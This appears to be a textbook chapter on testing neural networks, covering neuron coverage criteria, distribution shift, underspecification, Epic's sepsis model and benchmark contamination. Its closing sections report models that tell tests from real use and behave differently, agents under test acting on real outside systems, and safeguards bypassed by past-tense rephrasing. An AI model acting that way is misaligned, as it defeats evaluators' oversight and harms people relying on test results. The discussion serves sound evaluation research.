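Even a very small test set usually runs all of a neural network's code. In the digit reader, every image goes through the same few loops. Pei and colleagues examined 15 networks, for tasks from reading digits to detecting malware. For most of them, one random input ran every line of code, and ten random inputs did so for all 15. Reaching 100% line coverage with ten images therefore wouldn't show a tester that the digit reader misreads barred sevens, because that fault is in the weights.

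### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. An input activates a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold $t$ that the tester chooses. The neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons and $out(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.)

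Take a network of four neurons and three test images:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Barred 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the plain 7 activates only neuron 1, so coverage is 25%. The barred 7 also activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 50%. The 1 does not raise coverage further, although it is a different digit. With a threshold of 0.25, the same three images cover 75% of the neurons, and with a threshold of 0 they cover all four.

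This calculation doesn't use the network's answers. The barred 7 covers neuron 2 even if the network classifies it as a 2, so the tester still needs an oracle to detect the mistake.

The argument for this measure is that different neurons respond to different features. Pei and colleagues tested this on a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. A test set with a wider variety of digits therefore tends to activate more neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the hope behind such criteria, which is that tests with higher coverage exercise more of the network's behaviour and so leave fewer bugs undetected.

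But neuron coverage doesn't measure which neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, and has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". It might mistake a clown for a car because a red nose activates both neurons at once, which few ordinary pictures would do. A tester could cover both neurons with a photo of a red car and a photo of an ordinary face, and never try a clown. The post office's digit reader has 110 neurons after its input, so a tester needs at most 110 images to cover every neuron that any image can activate, but its middle layer alone can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

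*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two later, more detailed criteria. The first, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If neuron 1's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 4, the three images above reach two of the four sections. The second, surprise adequacy, measures how far the neurons' outputs for a test input are from their outputs for the training data. Testers can divide the range of surprise into bands and look for inputs in each, so that the test set includes both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

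### How DeepXplore generates tests

Neuron coverage can also guide a search for new tests. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, combines this search with differential testing of several networks trained for the same task. It works like this:

1. Take a seed image that all the networks classify the same way, for instance as a 7.
2. Pick one network at random to be the dissenter, and pick a neuron that no test has activated yet.
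3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect three things: the dissenter's confidence in the 7, the other networks' confidence in it, and the output of the inactive neuron.
4. Change the image slightly so that the dissenter's confidence falls while the others stay confident and the neuron's output rises.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the dissenter gives a different answer from the others. Save the image, record which neurons it activated, and move on to another seed.

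The search stops when the saved images reach the desired coverage. At each step it tries to increase

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence that image $x$ belongs to the original class $c$, network $j$ is the dissenter, and $f_n(x)$ is the inactive neuron's output. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to decide how much each goal matters.

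Unrestricted changes could turn the image into noise, so the tool allows only certain kinds. It can make the whole image lighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens.

In 2017, this was an impressive way to find errors. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreements. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. With the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

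These results don't show how much the coverage goal contributed, since the tool was also searching directly for disagreements. Pei and colleagues separated the two goals by generating images of digits three times with the coverage term switched on and three times with it off ($\lambda_2 = 0$). With the term on, neuron coverage was only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

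Pei and colleagues still considered the coverage term worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and many near-identical failures may come from one fault. But they measured diversity as the total change in pixel values between each generated image and its seed, so an image can score well either because it shows a new situation or because the search has distorted it more.

Their complete test set for three PDF malware detectors achieved full coverage, activating every neuron, but the detectors classified only about 96% of files correctly.

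### Evidence against neuron coverage

Other researchers soon doubted that coverage explained DeepXplore's success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) argued that the failures reported from high-coverage testing probably came from the search for adversarial inputs. Such a search is designed to find failures, and it also tends to produce unusual patterns of activity in the network, which raise coverage. Failures and coverage can therefore increase together even if covering more neurons does nothing to reveal faults.

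One way to check this is to use only natural inputs, without the adversarial search. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that when Li and colleagues did this, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found a positive correlation when the test sets included adversarial inputs, but no significant one when all the inputs were natural. This is what we would expect if Li and colleagues were right.

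Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a larger experiment on what happens when testers deliberately raise coverage. Four of their eight networks read digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them with two standard methods for making adversarial examples. They gave each method an added term that rewards even activity across a layer's neurons, which brings inactive neurons into use. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets.

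They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers across classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

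Both strong correlations between coverage and fooling the network came from the same digit-reading network and the same method of attack. The correlation was 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2 and −0.67 with a threshold of 0. A tester who saw only one of these figures could conclude that coverage is an excellent guide to failures or a harmful one.

The experiment is stronger evidence against maximising coverage than against measuring it. The attacks fooled the networks 65% of the time on average without the extra term, and 35% of the time with the term at its greatest strength. Some decline is to be expected when a search has a second goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn mainly against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, and don't claim that it is useless. They counted only successful attacks as defects, so their results don't address natural inputs that a network gets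 wrong.

Raising coverage doesn't seem to produce better networks either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* found that it does not improve robustness. The coverage measures correlated with one another, so using several may add less independent evidence than it appears to.

### Neural Coverage and its critics

One response to these results is to look for a better measure. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which avoids thresholds and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* and concluded that it does not work as a coverage criterion.

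For a single neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its outputs, the average squared distance from their mean. For a layer of $m$ neurons, it also includes the covariance of each pair, which measures whether their outputs rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{NLC}_{layer} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\mathrm{cov}(o_i, o_j)|$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and its covariance with itself is its variance. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

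Kim and colleagues show with an example that adding tests can lower the variance of a neuron's outputs. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If the tester adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set contains every test in the smaller one, so it can't be less thorough.

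Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore any tests that don't increase the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the later tests are ignored. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. On a large collection of photographs, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. On a collection of small pictures, the gap was at most 4.22%.

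Neural Coverage also has no upper limit, so a tester can't know how much remains to be covered or when to stop. Although the measure is supposed to reflect every layer, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues measured.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence in its favour. Yuan and colleagues had judged coverage measures by whether they ranked test sets in the expected order. They assumed, for example, that ordinary test images were more thorough than a smaller set of images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues created 101 networks with deliberate faults and checked how many each kind of test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse.

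### What defenders of coverage can still claim

Kim and colleagues, who do not object to coverage itself, point out that it differs from the ability to find faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass. On this view, a weak correlation between coverage and failures does not discredit a measure by itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that researchers have found a similarly weak link for code coverage, which engineers still use.

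This defence works better for code than for neurons. When a line of code has not run, a programmer can read it and work out which input would reach it. A tester can't read an inactive neuron this way, and the neuron may not correspond to anything the tester would recognise. The tester can search for an image that activates it, as DeepXplore does, but may still not learn what the tests were missing.

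A more practical argument is that coverage-guided searches find faults that other methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) agree that these searches are less effective than attacks that follow the network's gradients (the calculated effect of each pixel on the output). But networks they retrained on examples from gradient attacks still failed on the inputs that the coverage-guided search had found, so developers who used only gradient attacks would have missed those defects. Yan and colleagues (2020) also found that structural measures, which count parts of the network, and non-structural ones complement each other.

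The size of the test set may also matter. *NPC* (2022) proposes a criterion based on paths through the network that influence its decisions. With test sets of 500 inputs, this coverage correlated strongly with an even spread of answers across classes on every network tested. With sets of 100, the correlation was negative for some networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues used sets of 100 throughout, so neuron coverage might have done better on this measure with larger sets, though *NPC* tested a different criterion. It is also much easier to measure the spread directly, by counting the answers in each class.

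### Coverage in language models

Most of this research dealt with networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The models included members of the BERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA families, and the criteria ranged from simple neuron coverage to a version of Neural Coverage.

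Researchers compared inputs that made a model fail with inputs that merely contained noise. The failing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy ones. Almost all the extra coverage therefore seems to come from inputs being new, whether or not the model handles them correctly. Li and colleagues had suspected much the same of image classifiers seven years earlier.

The criteria did better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, coverage reflected how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 of 33 it reflected how many categories the inputs came from. Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of adversarial inputs, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

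Ren and colleagues conclude that the benefits may not justify the computation for models with so many neurons. BERT and GPT-2 are also tiny by 2026 standards, and larger models need more computation. Measuring neuron coverage also requires observing a model's neurons, which outsiders cannot do when the developer offers the model only as a service.

### Generated tests that no user would send

Generating tests to activate inactive neurons can produce images that no camera or scanner would. In an ordinary program, a check at the start usually rejects invalid input, so invalid tests cover only that check and the code that reports the error. A digit-recognition network normally has no such check. A meaningless pattern activates many of the same neurons as a real digit, and the network still outputs a digit.

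In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa measured how often this happens with three test generators, including DeepXplore. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same data as the network under test. This second network learns to compress and rebuild typical images, so it can estimate how likely an image is to belong with the training data. They chose the likelihood cut-off that best separated images like the training data from an unrelated collection, and called any image below it invalid.

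On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. Invalid tests also inflated coverage. For a digit reader with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, or 69.2%. Adding the first 100 invalid images raised the total to 42 neurons, or 80.8%. A team with a target of 80% coverage could therefore meet it by including images that its users would never send.

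Dola and colleagues modified the search so that it also favours images the autoencoder rates as likely, and this was effective at eliminating invalid tests. But the autoencoder's rating takes the place of human judgment about which images are valid. If the training data contains almost no barred sevens, an autoencoder trained on it may well rate a barred seven as unlikely, and the image would be rejected. Such a filter could remove meaningless patterns along with the rare but genuine inputs that the network most needs to be tested on. People would have to look at a sample of the rejected images to find out whether it does.

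### Covering conditions of use

An alternative to counting neurons is to list the conditions in which the system will work and check that the tests cover their combinations. For a driverless car, the list might contain four kinds of weather, three of lighting and five of road, which makes 60 combinations. If no test combines snow, darkness and a country road, the developers can see what is missing and know where and when to collect more images.

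This approach comes from tests of conventional machines. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a car's brakes. If engineers treat speeds from 30 to 80 km/h as one group, a test at 35 km/h also represents 72 km/h. Neural networks behave less uniformly within a group, as KataGo did with different rings of stones, so testers need many images of each combination. They can then estimate an error rate for each combination.

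Testing every combination soon takes too many tests as the list of conditions grows. Combinatorial testing needs fewer because it requires only that every pair of conditions appears in at least one test. In the driving example, 20 well-chosen tests, instead of all 60, can include every pairing of weather with lighting, weather with road, and lighting with road.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that complete coverage of the conditions is still not enough, because their proportions affect the measured accuracy. Suppose a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer promises a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. Two testers each choose 1,000 images:

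| Images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester's choice | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Another tester's choice | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers have covered dogs and cats thoroughly, yet one would accept the system and the other would reject it. They can reconcile their results if they know how common each animal is. If there are three dogs for every four cats, the expected accuracy is (3/7 × 85%) + (4/7 × 95%) = 90.7%, which meets the level the developer promised.

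Real conditions are harder to weigh because they depend on one another. Suppose it snows on 5% of days and winter is a quarter of the year. Both numbers fit a model in which it snows on 5% of summer days, and also one in which it snows only in winter, on 20% of winter days. A tester could record the probability of snow for every combination of season, temperature and region, but the tables quickly become unmanageable, and adding one category can mean revising many entries.

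Wiesbrock proposes a simpler description. The modeller states how common each condition is on its own and writes functions for the main dependencies, such as the effect of season on temperature. An algorithm then works out probabilities for the combinations. Testers can draw representative test cases from this model, calculate how many they need for a given accuracy target, or reweight the results of older tests. They can also compare the model with the training data to see which conditions are underrepresented in the data. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track.

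A representative sample can miss a rare condition such as fog at night, just as a random sample of mail can miss sevens written with a bar. Testers can instead run a fixed number of tests in each condition and then weight the results by how common each condition is, as in the calculation for cats and dogs. However, the modeller may have little data on unusual combinations of conditions.

### When the list is incomplete

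A more basic weakness of condition coverage is that testers can measure it only against their own list of conditions. Wiesbrock and Großmann define training data as complete when it represents every possible concept that the model of the conditions permits. If nobody thought to include a condition, leaving it untested can't lower the coverage score.

Suppose the list for a driverless car covers weather, lighting and road type but omits stopped school buses. The developers run 100 simulated tests in each of the 60 combinations, and the car passes all 6,000. Their coverage report shows 100%, but if the simulator creates only what is on the list, none of the tests included a stopped school bus.

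Assigning probabilities to the listed conditions doesn't reveal a missing one, because the probabilities already add up to 1. Suppose a digit reader is 99% accurate under the listed conditions, but 3% of the mail has a property that isn't on the list and reduces its accuracy to 40%. Its true accuracy is (0.97 × 99%) + (0.03 × 40%) = 97.2%. This breaches the post office's contract, but a tester who creates images from the list will report 99%.

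Testers have a better chance of noticing the omission if they take images from the real mail and use the list only to sort them. Barred sevens will then turn up even if the list mentions only pen thickness and slant. The testers will group them with ordinary sevens, and some of those groups will contain a few unexplained failures among many correct answers. Someone who looks at the failed images may notice the bar and add it to the list.

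## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

Images from real mail can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, but only if that mail resembles what the network will read later. A post office that collects all its images in June may install new scanners in autumn, and in December it will get Christmas cards addressed in gold ink. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was built and tested on. The rule of three and other estimates from samples assume there is no such difference, so when there is one, a network can do very well in its tests and badly in use.

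### Why a held-out test set misses accidental cues

Developers usually create a held-out test set by splitting one collection of data at random. The network was not trained on the test images, but they come from the same writers, scanners and months as the training images. If an incidental feature of the collection correlates with the right answer in the training images, it will also correlate with the right answer in the test images.

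Suppose the post office trains a network to tell ones from sevens. Staff scan most of the ones on one machine and most of the sevens on another, which has a speck of dust on its glass. The speck leaves a dark dot in the corner of 95% of the sevens but only 5% of the ones. One network learns to read the strokes and gets 94% of each digit right. Another ignores the strokes and answers 7 whenever it finds a dot. The developers test both on 500 ones and 500 sevens from the collection, and the post office then uses them with clean scanners:

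| Network | Ones right in the test | Sevens right in the test | Test accuracy | Accuracy with clean scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the strokes | 470 | 470 | 94% | 94% |
| Looks for the dot | 475 | 475 | 95% | 50% |

Without dots, the second network classifies every image as a 1, which is right half the time if the two digits are equally common. A developer who chose the network with the better test score would have chosen this one, even though it can't recognize either digit.

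A larger test set from the same collection would reduce the margin of error on the 95%, from about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images to 0.1 with 100,000, but it would still measure accuracy on images from the dusty scanner. Checking the labels wouldn't help either, because they are all correct.

Similar cues have turned up in medicine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis well. But the network was supposed to help doctors reach that judgement, before there was any ink. The doctors may also have known things that the photograph didn't show, in which case a network could get the best possible test score only by using the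 marks.

To detect a cue like this, testers need inputs on which the cue and the right answer disagree. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress tests" for tests that probe such behaviour. Testers can score groups of the existing test images separately, which would show that the dot network misread all 25 sevens without a dot. They can also erase the dot from one image at a time, as with metamorphic relations, and see whether the answer changes. Both methods require someone to suspect the dot. If testers used images from a different sorting office, accuracy would fall even if nobody had noticed the dot.

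### Networks with equal scores can behave differently

In the dust example, the wrong network fit the data better. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with what they call underspecified training processes, which can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model the developers get and how it behaves in new conditions.

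They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days someone is infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early data can determine this difference but not the two values separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second less than 5%.

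To see whether neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same program. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, which all started from one network trained on a much bigger collection and differed only in the last stage of training. They tested every copy on ordinary held-out photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs that shows objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

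| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied widely on pixelated ones. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 95% of the copies scored between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary photographs and between about 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on distorted ones, so a developer couldn't have used the ordinary scores to pick the copies that did better on distorted photographs.

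The seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and even the best seed reduced that loss by only a few points. On ObjectNet, the copies scored very similarly but often gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 24% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

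The evidence from medical networks points the same way but is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images could not easily explain the difference. They also trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. The variation was larger than chance would readily produce for only one of the four skin types they analysed (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons is not very surprising, and they call the analysis exploratory.

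The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some relied much more on gender stereotypes, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Across the versions, the correlation between how strongly the model associated an occupation with women and how many women work in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

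These models date from 2020 and are small by current standards, but the experiment matters to any team that retrains a network. A new version with the same test score may lack some behaviour that the old one had by luck, so the team has to repeat the stress tests as well. The team could also train several copies and keep the one that does best under stress. It would then need fresh stress tests to measure that copy's performance, for the same reason that developers don't report accuracy on the validation set they used to choose a model.

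### A sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

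Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Although this isn't a neural network, it also learns its weights from past data, so it can pick up accidental cues in the same way.

Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

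In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly.

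Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. But results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of the model ranged from 0.47, which is no better than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic had claimed.

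Epic and Michigan also defined sepsis differently, or in software testing terms used different oracles, so the gap between their figures should not be attributed entirely to the change of hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

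A later study at the same hospital avoided this problem by changing only the time at which it scored the model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adult patients:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

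A blood culture is a test for infection, and doctors order one when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think the model was picking up signs of this suspicion in the records, much as the skin network picked up ink. A score for the whole stay then gives the model credit for warning of infections that doctors already suspected.

Some of the drop could occur because early records contain less information about each patient, which makes prediction harder for any model. But the results for Epic's second version suggest that a drop this large is avoidable.

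### A model that held up

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan's. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the second version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

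Good results in a developer's tests can therefore carry over to other hospitals. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, which probably helped, but Wong and colleagues can't say how much it helped because they didn't test the model without the adjustment.

The sites still differed in ways that the AUC does not show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught far fewer cases. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients.

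The test also left out some of the patients who needed the model. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Using a model can also change the data researchers later use to evaluate it. Under the study's definition, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the hospitals recorded sepsis about as often as before and had already been using alerts from the first version.

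More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic, compared with 95 that used the second.

### Test questions in the training data

A test can also be misleading if it resembles the training data too closely. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people publish test questions and discuss the answers. If those questions and answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can repeat an answer without being able to work it out.

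Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions leaked into a model's training data. The model answers 60% of the other questions correctly and 95% of the leaked ones. Its score is (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 95%) = 67%, seven percentage points higher than its accuracy on the questions that didn't leak. The error is more serious when developers compare models, because a weaker model can score higher if its training data included more of the questions.

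Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that contamination can inflate scores and that most developers don't track or disclose it. Outsiders therefore usually don't know how much of a test leaked into the training data.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how much having seen the published fixes could raise a model's score. Of the set's 500 problems, GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 only because it had seen the fixes, they raised its score by 6.2 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if some were lucky guesses, and larger if the model also relied on remembered fixes to solve ordinary problems, where a correct answer arouses no suspicion.

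Testers can reduce contamination by keeping questions private or writing new ones after a model's training has ended. They can also compare the model's scores on old and new questions, but a lower score on the new ones is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally difficult. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people or to a model that finished training before either set existed.

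### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

The digit reader and the sepsis model each have one task, so testers can at least describe the conditions of use. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so its developer has to choose tests without knowing most of the uses. Bengio and colleagues, whose report covers research published before December 2025, describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

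One cause of the gap is that a test may not measure the ability it is meant to. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can sometimes pick the right answer from how the options are written. Another cause is that testers can't foresee every use. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

In one study, whose results closely resemble those on underspecification, researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company that changed its chatbot's tone and then reran only the standard benchmarks could easily conclude that nothing else had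 changed.

An average score can also hide poor results for some users. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. A test with nine American questions for every Ethiopian one would give an overall score of about 72%, which would be a poor guide for an Ethiopian user.

Bengio and colleagues also cite two studies of AI in actual work. One covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. In the other, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is probably out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is a better reason for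 caution, because many companies judge these tools by asking the people who use them.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's website, recommends adapting tests to different languages and uses and repeating them throughout a system's life. The sepsis studies support this advice. Hospitals learned how well Epic's model worked by testing it on their own patients, which was possible because they had records of those patients' outcomes. A company with a general-purpose chatbot often never learns whether the chatbot's advice was good.

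### Models that can tell a test from real use

All the tests so far rely on a system treating an input the same way whether or not it is part of a test. This is true of the digit reader, which has no information about who supplied the image, but it is less certain for language models. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that models sometimes behave differently in the two settings. A test could therefore fail to reveal a dangerous ability.

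The effect on a measurement depends on how often the model detects a test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of certain requests in ordinary use but to none when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1%, and running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in that figure. They could correct for this by counting only the tests the model failed to detect, provided they can identify those tests reliably and the requests in them are typical of real ones.

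The size of the problem in practice is uncertain. A model may detect a test and still give the answer it would have given otherwise. Much of the evidence that models behave differently in different settings comes from experiments designed to elicit such differences, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not carry over to real use.

Testers can make tests harder to detect by making them more realistic, for example by giving an AI agent working tools and a plausible task. But realistic tests need careful isolation. In 2026, some agents under test acted on real outside systems because testers had misconfigured the test environments.

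## What proof can cover that testing cannot

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

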